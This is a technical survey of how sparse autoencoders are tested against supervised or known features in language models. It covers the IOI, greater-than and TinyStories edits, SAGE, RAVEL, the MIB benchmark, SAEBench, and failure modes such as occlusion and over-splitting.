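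Most of those full-distribution SAEs had only 2 to 12 active latents on an average piece of web text. If the numbers are similar on IOI prompts, 32 changes would usually be enough to replace every active latent. Some edits failed even with 32 changes. This and the poor sufficiency scores suggest that the information was missing from the reconstruction, not just scattered over too many latents.

A month later, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) reported much better results in *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*. They considered their earlier comparison unfair to SAEs, because they had trained the SAEs in a very simple way and chosen them by general metrics. They now used a better training schedule that replaced dead latents twice. At each location, they compared 56 versions of an SAE, from 14 points in training and four penalty strengths, and kept the one whose edits came closest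 to the counterfactual activations. They also tried Gated SAEs, which consistently did better than L1/ReLU SAEs.

They did not test which of these changes helped. One of them, choosing the SAE by how well it edits, requires prompts and labels that people usually lack when they turn to an SAE. They relied less on this kind of selection for the TopK results, which they added later that month. They fixed the number of active latents at three and used only the last checkpoint. TopK still did better than Gated overall, though not in interpretation-aware editing of the indirect object.

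Makelov (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, presented this work at a workshop. The abstract is slightly more cautious than the title, since it describes the SAEs as "on par" with the supervised dictionary in one sentence and says in another that TopK SAEs "can almost match" it. The ICLR version combines the old and new results:

| SAE | Training data | Editing compared with the supervised dictionary |
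|---|---|---|
| TopK, three active latents | IOI prompts | Competitive, and the best of the SAEs |
| Gated | IOI prompts | Competitive |
| L1/ReLU | IOI prompts | Markedly worse with two changes, only marginally better with more |
| L1/ReLU with random decoder directions that stay fixed | IOI prompts | Significantly worse than with trained directions |
| L1/ReLU | Web text | Worse than the L1/ReLU task SAEs, and sometimes ineffective even with 32 changes |

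The Gated and TopK SAEs came closest to the supervised dictionary when latents could be chosen without regard to their interpretations. Choosing latents by F1 score made the edits noticeably worse, so some of the latents useful for editing were not the ones that best matched a name or the order of the names.

The SAE with fixed random directions is a control that still learns when to turn each latent on. Its failure shows that the modest success of the trained L1/ReLU SAEs came from their learned directions. In the preprint, however, SAEs with random directions did about as well as the full-distribution SAEs, so training on the task itself apparently helped as much on this test as learning directions from web text.

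Shrinkage may explain part of the L1/ReLU SAEs' difficulty with these edits. The edit subtracts latents from the actual activation, so if the SAE underestimates the strength of "Mary", some of it remains. If the L1 penalty halves every latent's strength, swapping "Mary" for "Mike" leaves half of "Mary" and adds half of "Mike", so the edited activation does not clearly favor either name. Gated and TopK SAEs avoid most of this bias. Makelov and colleagues did not test this explanation, but rescaling an L1/ReLU SAE's latents before editing could test it.

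### What the successful SAEs had in their favour

A task SAE is trained on activations in which little varies except the names, their order, the object and the place. If the circuit's description is right, much of that variation is the information that the supervised features represent, so an SAE that reconstructs the activations well has little else to learn. Activations on ordinary text vary in many more ways. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) estimated that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small have several unrelated roles. A task SAE is trained only on the IOI task, so it never has to separate a head's role in that task from its other roles.

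The limit of three active latents also came from the reference, which uses three features for each prompt. Training did not specify which three things the SAE should represent, so it is still notable that its latents could edit single attributes. But someone studying an unfamiliar task would not know to choose three. Makelov and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs with 6, 12 and 24 active latents, but the comparison in the ICLR version uses only the SAEs with three. The edit accuracy of the others would show how much the right number matters.

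Having few active latents also makes the test easier. Replacing one latent changes a third of the reconstruction on average if three are active, but only 4% if 25 are active, so in the second case even a very good SAE might need several changes to replace a name. This may be partly why, in *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, L0 predicted editing success better than the share of the logit difference that the reconstruction recovered. Perhaps an SAE with more active latents should be allowed more changes, using the weight removed to guard against overwriting the activation.

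The post also compared decoder directions with the supervised features. Latents resembled the features for the indirect object fairly closely but not those for the order. Makelov and colleagues suspect that the SAEs had split the order over several latents. The Gated SAEs edited better than the L1/ReLU SAEs but matched the supervised directions slightly less well, so a score based only on cosine similarity would have ranked them lower.

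It remains unclear how a Gated or TopK SAE trained on web text would do on the IOI circuit, because all the successful SAEs combined a newer design with training on task data, while the full-distribution SAEs had the old design. The experiment shows that an SAE can come close to a supervised dictionary under favourable conditions, but it gives much less evidence that the general-purpose SAEs most people use would do so.

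### Editing on two other tasks

Makelov and colleagues tried the same approach on the greater-than task, also in GPT-2 Small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1715 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 15. They trained L1/ReLU task SAEs on seven attention heads from the known circuit for this task and edited the starting year, which ranged from 1701 to 1720. When they exchanged two latents, the model's prediction matched the one for the counterfactual year 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit. The edit therefore closed 84% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect match.

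The design that did badly on IOI succeeded here, and the task may explain why. These prompts vary only in the year and the noun, such as "war", so the year probably dominates the activations. An edit that replaces almost everything would then be correct, and two latents could be enough. The result shows that the method works on a second circuit, but only weakly tests whether SAEs can separate attributes.

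The other task is harder for the SAEs. Makelov and colleagues used a 33-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. Each prompt describes a child who loves an animal and a sport, and ends with "So Tom really loved both". The model can continue with either one, so its activation at "both" has to represent both the animal and the sport. The prompts used six kinds of animal and nine sports.

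Because either continuation is correct, they scored the animal and the sport separately. A prediction for the animal counted as correct if the right animal had a higher logit than the other five, so random guessing would score about 17%. The figures for editing the animal were:

| | Correct animal | Correct sport |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 75.9% | 85.5% |
| True counterfactual activation patched in | 77.1% | Within about 2 points of no edit |
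| Supervised edit | 73% | 82.8% |

In the two lower rows, the correct animal is the new one. The supervised features therefore changed the animal almost as well as the true activation did and left the sport mostly alone. The SAEs were TopK SAEs trained on the whole TinyStories dataset, with 8,192 or 16,384 latents, of which 32 or 64 were active at a time. They explained a good share of the variance, but exchanging two, four, six or even eight latents changed the target attribute less than the supervised edit did. The other attribute stayed nearly unchanged.

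This is the only one of the three tasks where a newer design had to learn from general text, and it fell short. The result is hard to compare with the IOI result because the model, the task and the location in the network all differ. Eight changes are also a much smaller share of 32 or 64 active latents than two changes were of three. Results for larger budgets, together with the weight removed, would show whether these SAEs had spread the animal over many latents or hardly represented it.

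### What the latents respond to

For the interpretability test, Makelov and colleagues looked for a short description of the prompts on which each latent fires. They scored many candidate descriptions by F1 and kept the best one. The candidates included single attribute values ("the indirect object is Mary"), intersections ("the indirect object is Mary, and she comes first") and unions of up to ten names, or up to 30 for the full-distribution SAEs. They also tried a few other properties, such as the gender commonly associated with a name.

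Scoring a latent against unions of names can raise its F1 a lot. Suppose a latent fires exactly when the indirect object is one of five equally common names. For any one of these names, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33, but for the union of all five its F1 is 1. A latent that fired at random could not get a high score this way, because ten of the 216 names cover less than 5% of the prompts. But a latent may score highly on a union of names with nothing obvious in common.

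One latent in the output of the name mover head L9H9 has an F1 of 0.86 for a union of 23 names. Twelve of the names begin with E, such as Emily and Ethan, and the others include Jeremiah, Keith and Alice. On web text, Makelov and colleagues found a latent, apparently this one, that fires before words beginning with E and raises their logits. It therefore probably responds to more than names, and the list of names describes it only loosely. Another latent in the same SAE responds to a single name, Ashley, with an F1 of 0.95.

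Many latents scored above 0.8 in both full-distribution and task SAEs. Between 25 and 1,176 latents of a full-distribution SAE got a description, depending on the head and the type of activation. The descriptions fit the circuit. Latents in the duplicate-token heads mostly indicate the repeated name, those in the induction heads indicate positions, and those in the values and outputs of the name movers indicate the name to copy. The latents also added details to the known circuit. For example, L7H3, an S-Inhibition head, was the only head with many latents for gender.

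Kissane and colleagues also found latents that matter in the IOI circuit, using SAEs that were not specific to the task. They trained one SAE for each layer on the outputs of all its heads together, so that a latent could represent something several heads write jointly. In layers 5 and 6, where the circuit's induction heads are, they found latents for position, and their analysis filled a gap in the earlier account of the circuit. These SAEs had about 20 active latents on an average input. They had no supervised dictionary for comparison, so they couldn't measure how much of the circuit's information the SAEs missed.

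These studies' results are consistent if finding a relevant latent is much easier than controlling an attribute with two latents. A latent could fire exactly when the indirect object is Mary, giving it a perfect F1 score, and still contribute only a small part of what the head writes about her. The full-distribution SAEs of Makelov and colleagues had many latents with high F1 scores, but even when latents were chosen by those scores, it took many changes to produce a noticeable effect.

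They therefore tested the causal role of the described latents as a group. In the task SAEs, keeping only latents with an F1 of at least 0.6 preserved much of the model's performance, and removing those latents destroyed much of it. In the name movers' outputs, they also replaced the values of some latents with those from a counterfactual prompt. Replacing the latents with an F1 above 0.6 usually changed the answer to the new name, and replacing all the others usually did not.

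At a threshold of 0.8, replacing only the latents above the threshold often failed to produce the new name, but holding those latents fixed while replacing all the others was enough to keep the original name. This is probably because the rest of the model was still processing the original prompt, which favours the original name. Keeping the name is therefore an easier test than changing it, and only changing it shows that the latents can control the output.

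*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* describes an SAE latent that predicts when GPT-2 Small will fail at IOI, but whose removal does not fix the failures. The study used a public SAE for the residual stream to compare prompts on which the model succeeded with those on which it failed. The latent most strongly associated with failure fired on 42 of the 61 failures and only 3 of the 239 successes, which gives an F1 of 0.79 for "the model fails". This latent responds to the word "keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", and removing the latent's contribution at every token changed accuracy on those prompts from 6.7% to 4.4%. Nine other latents were almost as strongly associated with failure, so removing this one may have left most of the information about "keys" in place. The experiment rules out this latent as the sole cause of the failures,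 but testing whether the model's representation of "keys" is responsible would require editing the whole group.

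## Extending the test to other tasks and larger models

The IOI test takes a lot of work to repeat. It requires a circuit that someone has worked out by hand, and separate SAEs for the queries, keys, values and outputs of its attention heads. Researchers evaluating an SAE for a newer model usually have no such circuit, and the SAE is often trained on the whole residual stream rather than a single head.

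Later tests avoid this work by finding the relevant components automatically, or by using known facts instead of a circuit, such as which country a city is in. They also help show whether the general-purpose SAEs did badly on IOI because of something specific to that task.

### Finding cross-sections by attribution patching

Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, kept the supervised dictionary and the tests of sufficiency, necessity and editing, but automated the search for places to apply them. For each attribute of a task, they take pairs of prompts that differ only in that attribute, such as the name of the indirect object. For each connection between two attention heads, called an edge, they want to know how much the logit difference would change if the receiving head got the other head's output from the second prompt while everything else stayed the same. GPT-2 Small has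 28,512 such edges, counting the receiving head's queries, keys and values separately, and testing each one directly would take a separate run of the model.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects together:

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{corr} - e_{clean}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{clean}}$$

$L$ is the logit difference, and $e_{clean}$ and $e_{corr}$ are the activations passing along the edge on the original and altered prompts. The estimate multiplies the change in the activation by the sensitivity of the logit difference to that activation. It takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass to compute the sensitivities.

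The estimate is accurate only if $L$ changes roughly in a straight line. Suppose $L = e^2$ and the activation would go from 0 to 2. The true change is 4, but the slope at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0 and the edge looks irrelevant. Venhoff and colleagues therefore average the slopes on the two prompts:

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{corr} - e_{clean}) \cdot \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{clean}} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{corr}}\right)$$

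In the example, this gives 2 × (0 + 4)/2 = 4, the correct answer, although more complicated curves would still cause errors.

They averaged the estimated edge scores over 250 pairs of prompts and kept the 300 strongest edges in the smaller models and 1,600 in Gemma-2-2B. They grouped edges that raise the logit difference separately from edges that lower it, so that each group would have a consistent effect. Because the edge scores are only estimates, they then replaced growing subsets of each group with mean activations, kept the subset with the largest effect, and dropped groups with weak effects.

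The search covered only attention heads, and only tokens from the last labelled attribute onwards. On IOI, this leaves out the previous-token heads, which act near the start of the sentence. For the heads that the search found, SAGE computes a least-squares dictionary and fits the strength of each feature to the activation being reconstructed. The fitted strengths make this reference more flexible than the fixed-strength dictionary that Makelov and colleagues used.

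### Applying a residual-stream SAE to a single head

Each head's output is one term in the sum that makes up the residual stream, so Venhoff and colleagues apply an SAE trained on the sum to one head's contribution:

1. Encode the residual stream and list the active latents.
2. Compute the dot product of each latent's decoder direction with the head's output $h$, and keep the latents whose dot product is at least average.
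3. Find the strengths $c$ with which the kept latents best rebuild the head's output. If $F$ is the matrix of their decoder directions, the least-squares solution is $c = (F^\top F)^{-1} F^\top h$.

On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 on both sufficiency and necessity, and in every group of edges, more than 90% of its edits succeeded. Two public SAEs, with 32,000 and 128,000 latents, did much worse. When the experimenters edited the subject or the order of the names, even 16 changes often failed to affect the model's prediction. The larger SAE did better than the smaller one, and extra changes helped it with one group of edits to the indirect object.

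This reference was easier to build than the original. The prompts used only ten names and two sentence templates, so the 10,000 prompts used to build the dictionary include at most 400 distinct ones. The test template differs from one of those two templates in little more than the place and the object. A supervised dictionary should do well on such uniform data, whereas the SAEs had to represent ordinary text.

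The second task was induction, in which a prompt starts to repeat an earlier string of tokens and the model should complete the repetition. Most language models can do this, so the task can be used to compare them. The supervised dictionary scored above 0.9 on sufficiency and necessity in Pythia 70M, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, and over 80% of its edits succeeded. The SAEs did worse in all three models. In Pythia 70M, making more changes helped to edit the token that the model should predict, but hardly helped to edit the token before it or the order.

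The clearest sign of partial success was on Gemma-2-2B. For one group of edits, the model never gave the counterfactual answer without an edit, but gave it between 40% and 50% of the time after 16 changes. With only two changes, the SAE with 65,000 latents succeeded 25% of the time and the one with 16,000 about 5% of the time. A wider dictionary may do better here because it has room for latents that represent individual names.

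### Whether the projection is fair to the SAE

In some ways, the projection favors the SAE. It replaces the strengths that the encoder computed with the ones that best fit the head's output, so it doesn't penalize the SAE for shrinkage. The fitted strengths can even be negative, although an SAE's own latent activations never are.

But the projection can also make a correct SAE fail the test. Suppose an earlier layer writes a feature into the residual stream with strength 1, and a head then removes it by writing the same direction with strength −1. A correct SAE then leaves the feature's latent off, so the latent is missing from the list in step 1 and the projection cannot rebuild what the head did. If the head only weakens the feature, the latent stays active, but its dot product with the head's output is negative, so step 2 will usually exclude it. Several heads in the IOI circuit suppress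 something, although they may do so by writing new directions instead of cancelling old ones.

Venhoff and colleagues argue that a good SAE must represent any important direction that a head writes, because otherwise it could not reconstruct the residual stream. But one head's output may add too little variance to the residual stream for training to reward capturing it. Missing that output would be a fault for someone studying this circuit, though an SAE trained on that head alone might capture it.

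They didn't compare the projection with SAEs trained on single heads. They point out that their IOI results resemble those of Makelov and colleagues' full-distribution SAEs, but both sets of SAEs did badly, and a faulty projection would produce the same resemblance. A better control would add the supervised features to the SAE's dictionary as extra latents, use the labels to activate the right ones, and repeat the projection. If the edits still failed, the projection procedure would be at fault.

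### Changing one fact about a city

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations instead of a circuit. For example, an activation at the word "Paris" should carry the city's country, continent and language, and *RAVEL* tests whether a method can change one of these without changing the others. It includes only facts that the model already gets right.

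To test a supposed feature for the continent, the experimenter runs "Paris is in the continent of" and gives that feature the value it has at "Tokyo" in "Tokyo is a large city". The model should now answer "Asia". The same replacement in "People in Paris speak" should leave "French" as the answer. Cause is the share of prompts on which the target attribute changes as intended, and Isolation is the share on which the other attributes stay the same. The final score is their average:

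$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

A method that changes nothing has a Cause of 0 and an Isolation of 1, and one that replaces the whole activation has a Cause of 1 and an Isolation of 0, so both score 0.5. These trivial methods score higher if the two cities often share an attribute, as Paris and Rome share a continent, because the answer is then right whether or not anything changed.

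A perfect score may be impossible. Country implies continent, so a model that places Paris in Japan could reasonably place it in Asia too. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may be impossible to separate fully in a given model. A low score for an SAE is therefore hard to interpret without a supervised method's score for comparison, which shows how much separation is possible.

The usual choice is distributed alignment search (DAS). It learns a rotation of the activation space in which swapping a chosen group of coordinates between two prompts changes the answer as intended. It is trained on swaps labelled with the correct outcome, so it optimises what the test measures. A version trained on several attributes at once was the best method that Huang and colleagues tried on Llama2-7B.

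### Four public SAEs on GPT-2 Small

In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) used the country and continent questions from RAVEL. GPT-2 Small is weak at geography, so they included five examples in each prompt. They also used only cities with one-token names, which left 40.

To choose which latents to swap, the experimenters trained a mask with one number per latent. Each number sets how much of the latent's value comes from the second city, and the experimenters gradually forced these numbers to 0 or 1. They did the same with neurons, here the individual dimensions of the residual stream. The table gives the Disentangle scores in percent. Both Apollo SAEs were trained to produce reconstructions that preserve the model's output, and one was also trained to preserve the activations in later layers.

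| | Country edited, layer 1 | Country edited, layer 5 | Continent edited, layer 1 | Continent edited, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 94 | 96 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 73 | 72 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE (TopK) | 73 | 70 | 73 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE (L1/ReLU) | 43 | 64 | 45 | 62 |
| Apollo SAE, model output | 54 | 44 | 52 | 39 |
| Apollo SAE, output and later layers | 59 | 44 | 57 | 40 |

The DAS scores show that the model keeps the two facts in separable directions. Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that none of the SAEs comes close to the DAS scores and that only the OpenAI SAE does as well as neurons.

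Matching neurons is probably a weaker result than it sounds. To edit the country in layer 1, the mask replaced 89% of the neurons, which gave the right country in 96% of cases but the right continent in only 46%. To edit the continent, it replaced 12% of them, which gave the right country in 97% of cases and the right continent in 48%. These results look like those of two trivial methods, replacing almost all the neurons and replacing almost none, on a set in which nearly half of the pairs share a continent. If so, a score in the low 70s shows hardly any separation between country and continent. The OpenAI SAE's accuracies in layer 1 follow nearly the same pattern.

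The other SAEs scored below this level, at least partly because their reconstructions damage the model's knowledge. With the Bloom SAE's reconstruction in layer 1 and no edit, the model could answer only about half of the questions. The Apollo SAE trained on both objectives left the model with 1% of its knowledge in layer 1, yet after an edit to the country the model named the right country 86% of the time, which is hard to explain. These SAEs were poor tools for editing the two facts, but the low scores don't show whether the main cause was the latents or the reconstruction error.

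### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of test to more tasks and larger models in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. In its causal-variable track, they describe a task as a small algorithm with named variables, and a method has to identify features in the model that play the role of one variable.

For two-digit addition, one variable is the carry from the ones digits. In 17 + 25 = 42, the ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If the algorithm adds 17 and 25 but takes its carry from 30 + 47, it gets 32. The experimenter makes the same swap in the language model, replacing only the features that supposedly hold the carry. If the model also answers 32, the swap counts as a match. The score is the share of swaps that match.

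In the IOI test, edits were judged against the model's own output with the true counterfactual activation patched in. Here, they are judged against the output of the hypothetical algorithm, so a low score can mean either that the features are wrong or that the model doesn't use this algorithm.

The multiple-choice questions have two variables, the position of the correct choice and its letter. For the question "A box is brown. What color is a box?", the correct choice might be fourth in the list and have the letter D. The counterfactual prompts change both the order and the letters, so swapping the position and swapping the letter lead to different answers. The benchmark also includes school science questions from the ARC dataset and part of RAVEL.

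Mueller and colleagues used public SAEs for Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B and trained masks to select the latents. Each cell gives the percentage of matches, averaged over layers, for Gemma and then for Llama:

| Task and variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, position | 77 / 77 | 63 / 66 | 51 / 58 | 44 / 46 |
| Multiple choice, letter | 95 / 94 | 84 / 86 | 73 / 80 | 61 / 77 |
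| ARC, position | 76 / 74 | 63 / 69 | 54 / 55 | 43 / 47 |
| ARC, letter | 88 / 88 | 82 / 85 | 70 / 74 | 63 / 68 |
| Addition, carry | 31 / 54 | 33 / 47 | 32 / 38 | 29 / 35 |
| RAVEL, continent | 75 / 75 | 66 / 68 | 64 / 64 | 48 / 53 |
| RAVEL, country | 57 / 58 | 53 / 53 | 49 / 50 | 49 / 47 |
| RAVEL, language | 62 / 63 | 54 / 58 | 53 / 55 | 45 / 47 |

Averaged across layers, SAE latents did worse than neurons in all 16 comparisons, by 1 to 14 points. When each method used its best layer, the SAEs led in three comparisons, by one point each. The neuron baseline was more meaningful here than in the GPT-2 experiment because it usually did much better than replacing the whole activation.

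The addition results on Gemma can't be used to evaluate SAEs, since no method did better than chance. Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, and the model may not use a carry variable. On the other tasks, DAS shows that better linear features exist.

Some of the SAEs' shortfall probably comes from information they fail to capture. In the best layer for the multiple-choice letter, replacing Gemma's whole activation gave the right answer every time, while replacing SAE latents did so 90% of the time. A mask that selected every latent would replace everything the SAE had captured, so either the SAE missed some of the information about the letter or training failed to find that mask. Training could have failed because the mask has far more entries to learn for an SAE than for neurons, and the multiple-choice task had only about 100 examples. Mueller and colleagues also did not tune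 any of the methods exhaustively.

The benchmark score does not take into account how many units a method uses. A mask may select hundreds of neurons that nobody could interpret individually and still score slightly higher than an SAE that uses a few interpretable latents. The results are therefore most relevant to people who want to locate or change a known variable.

*MIB* has no SAE score for IOI. On this task, it tests whether methods can separate the name and the position in the outputs of the four S-Inhibition heads. DAS had the lowest error, and swapping whole heads had the highest. *MIB* was later the basis for a competition, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with nonlinear components improved substantially on the earlier results for causal variables. Some of these variables may therefore not correspond to single directions. If so, no dictionary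 of directions could match the best methods.

### Which SAEBench metrics use known labels

SAEBench compares SAEs only with one another and with a few simple baselines, but it covers many more of them. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, all on the same data in the same order. The SAEs have 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Six of its eight metrics use labels:

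| Metric | Labels | What it measures | Runs the edited model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, with L0 | None | How well the model predicts text from the reconstruction | Yes |
| Automated interpretability | None | Whether a description predicts when a latent fires | No |
| Sparse probing | 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as a text's language or a person's profession | How well one or a few latents detect the property | No |
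| Feature absorption | First letter of a token | How much of the letter's direction comes from latents other than the main ones | No |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Pairs of properties, such as profession and gender | Whether removing a few latents cures a classifier of a bias | No |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Several classes, such as professions | Whether removing a few latents harms the classifier for one class only | No |
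| RAVEL | Facts about cities and Nobel laureates | Whether one fact can change alone | Yes |
| Unlearning | Biology texts, other texts and exam questions | Whether the model loses only its knowledge of biology | Yes |

In SCR, for example, researchers train a classifier to recognise professions from biased data, such as a set in which all the doctors are men. They then remove the latents most closely linked to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at telling professions apart.

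As with board positions, these labels may not match the model's own features. Also, SCR and TPP measure an edit's effect on classifiers that the researchers trained, so a high score doesn't show that the edit would change the model's behaviour.

### What SAEBench found about SAE designs

At L0 values between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics: feature absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. All five use labels. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs did better on loss recovered, which doesn't use labels. Plain L1/ReLU SAEs did worst on loss recovered, absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. But those with 65,000 latents and an unusually high L0, above 200, did best at detecting a property with a single latent.

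Wider SAEs scored better on loss recovered and automated interpretability. However, absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and SCR scores fell for most other designs. Removing more latents from the wider SAEs did not eliminate the drop in SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that wider SAEs split general concepts into narrower ones, which the nested Matryoshka dictionaries discourage. Wider SAEs did better in SAGE, perhaps because its edits mostly concern specific tokens, where splitting does less harm than it does to a general property such as a first letter.

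RAVEL and TPP scores were highest at an L0 above 400, far outside the usual range. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that very sparse SAEs have to combine several concepts in one latent. SAEs with a high L0 also reconstruct activations better, and this alone could help on RAVEL, where the model has to answer from the edited reconstruction. But adding the reconstruction error back did not help and often lowered the score by about 0.02, perhaps because the error still contains information about the original city.

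A supervised method similar to DAS scored 0.87 on SAEBench's version of RAVEL. Chanin measured 0.71 for a public Gemma-2-2B SAE with 65,000 latents. Since trivial methods score at least 0.5, this SAE improved on them by at most a little over half as much as the supervised method did. Some of that score may not reflect what the SAE learned, because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that frozen baselines match trained SAEs on causal editing.

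In his 2026 audit of SAEBench, Chanin also built synthetic versions of SCR, TPP and sparse probing and applied them to 35 SAEs trained on the *SynthSAEBench* data. He could then check whether SAEs with better scores had recovered the planted features. As a control, he added a perfect dictionary with the true directions and activations. With ten latents removed, the perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Among the trained SAEs, the rank correlation between SCR and MCC was 0.65 with ten latents removed and −0.64 with 500.

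One possible explanation is that a perfect SAE has a single latent for the unwanted property. Removing that latent is enough, and removing another nine or 499 can only damage something else. Removing more latents would help an SAE that spreads the property over many of them.

TPP with ten latents had no correlation with MCC (−0.03). On Gemma-2-2B, both SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents fell as training went on. Chanin advises against using either metric.

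Sparse probing did better, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.76 for single planted features that the SAEs had room to represent. But when it could use 16 latents, its accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE. It therefore barely distinguished good SAEs from mediocre ones, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A newer version called sae-probes uses 113 datasets instead of five and was the most reliable metric in the audit. The synthetic test could not include RAVEL because RAVEL requires a language model to edit, and Chanin left out absorption because it diagnoses one specific failure.

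Without SCR and TPP, the case for Matryoshka SAEs rests on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. The original *SynthSAEBench* ranking also supports it.

The ranking may still depend on the model. Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on SCR in Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the small model having learned the labelled concepts less well. The largest models in any of these tests are Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B, both from 2024. Chanin compared SAE designs on only one language model, Gemma-2-2B.

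## How to tell in which way an SAE has missed the known features

An SAE can score low against known features for several reasons, and fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, widening an SAE reduces one kind of mixing between features but makes another more likely. When the right features are known, the pattern of errors often shows which problem the SAE has.

### Occlusion

Makelov and colleagues found latents for most indirect-object names but very few subject names in the queries of the name mover head L10H0. The head relies on both kinds of name. Each name is about equally common in the two roles, so the bias towards frequent features seen on synthetic data does not explain the difference.

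To rule out poor training settings, they trained SAEs with a wide range of L1 penalties and dictionary sizes. They used 100,000 prompts, more than the roughly 93,000 possible combinations of names and order, and trained for up to 6,000 passes through the data. The table gives the share of the 216 names for which at least one latent reached an F1 of at least 0.5, with ranges covering dictionaries of 1,024 to 8,192 latents.

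| L1 coefficient | Indirect-object names found | Subject names found |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 81–85% | 5–10% |
| 0.2 | 38–63% | 1–6% |
| 0.04 | 4–54% | 0% |

The supervised dictionary needs only 434 features, so a shortage of latents can't explain the gap. Makelov and colleagues noticed that the supervised features for indirect objects were somewhat longer than those for subjects, and suspected that SAEs favour stronger features.

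The L1 loss favours features that fire more strongly. If a feature fires with strength $m$ and has a latent that points exactly along it, shrinkage reduces the latent's activation to $m - \lambda/2$, and having the latent lowers the loss by $(m - \lambda/2)^2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a latent for a feature of strength 3 lowers the loss by 6.25, and one for a feature of strength 2 lowers it by only 2.25. With $\lambda = 4$, the latent for the stronger feature still lowers the loss by 1, but the latent for the weaker feature doesn't lower it at all. A modest difference in strength can therefore make a large difference in how much a latent lowers the loss.

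They tested the idea by subtracting a fraction of the correct indirect-object feature from every activation and training new SAEs on the result. As the fraction rose from 0 to 1, the SAEs found fewer indirect objects and steadily more subjects. SAEs could therefore learn the subject names, but the stronger features had been interfering.

Strength is probably only part of the explanation. Makelov and colleagues also built artificial activations by adding one strong and one weak random vector, with average lengths copied from L10H0. SAEs easily found the strong vectors. They had more trouble with the weak ones only when a match required an F1 of 0.9, whereas in the real head the difference is large even at 0.5. The table also shows that a weaker penalty did not help the subject names, as it should have if strength were the whole explanation.

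Subtracting the stronger features works well for diagnosing the problem, but it requires labels, so it is not much help in fixing the problem on an unfamiliar task. The experiments varied an L1 penalty, so they do not show whether TopK SAEs miss the same names.

### Over-splitting

For the same head, the SAEs had the opposite problem with the order of the names. This attribute has only two values, but the SAEs often divided it among ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with the same order, the sets hardly overlapped, and Makelov and colleagues could find no clear meaning in them. Meanwhile, most subject names had no latent at all.

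An attribute that is split across several latents looks lost when each latent is scored alone. Suppose ten latents each fire on a different tenth of the ABB prompts and on nothing else. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so its F1 is 0.18, but predicting ABB whenever any of the ten fires gives an F1 of 1. Scoring this union distinguishes a split attribute from a missing one. The experimenter should choose the latents on one set of prompts and score them on another. The union also has to beat 0.67, the F1 of a latent that is always on.

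Meaningless subsets suggest overfitting, in which the SAE memorises accidents of its training data, but overfitting doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. If it were, training from a new random start or on new prompts should give unrelated subsets. Makelov and colleagues tried both and found that the latents for the order resembled each other across runs more than chance would predict.

They then looked for a case where splitting lowers the loss however much data there is. Their toy model has two clusters in 100 dimensions. A coin flip decides whether each activation starts as a fixed vector $\mu$ of length 2 or its opposite $-\mu$, and random noise of variance 1 is then added in every dimension. The clusters overlap so little that more than 95% of the points can be assigned to the correct cluster. The intuitive solution has two latents, one pointing along $\mu$ and one along $-\mu$.

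This pair of latents can explain very little of the activation. The average squared length of an activation is 104, with 4 from the cluster centre and 100 from the noise. Both latents lie on a single line, so even a perfect reconstruction along that line removes only 5 (4 from the centre and 1 from the noise) and leaves an error of 99. Any dictionary that captures some of the remaining noise with a small sparsity penalty can do better.

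Makelov and colleagues compared the ideal pair with a random dictionary. They drew 1,000 encoder directions from the same two-cluster distribution, scaled them to unit length for the decoder, and gave every latent the same threshold. Each latent fires on activations that lie in its direction, which come more often from its own cluster, and reconstructs part of their noise as well as part of $\mu$. For each L1 coefficient, they compared the best versions of the random dictionary and the ideal pair. The random dictionary had the lower total loss at every coefficient up to about 7, beyond which the ideal pair hardly fired.

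They distinguish over-splitting from plain overfitting because nobody fitted the random directions to a training set. The advantage of those directions therefore does not come from memorising particular examples and would remain with unlimited data. When they trained SAEs with many latents on the toy data, the SAEs also used many of those latents.

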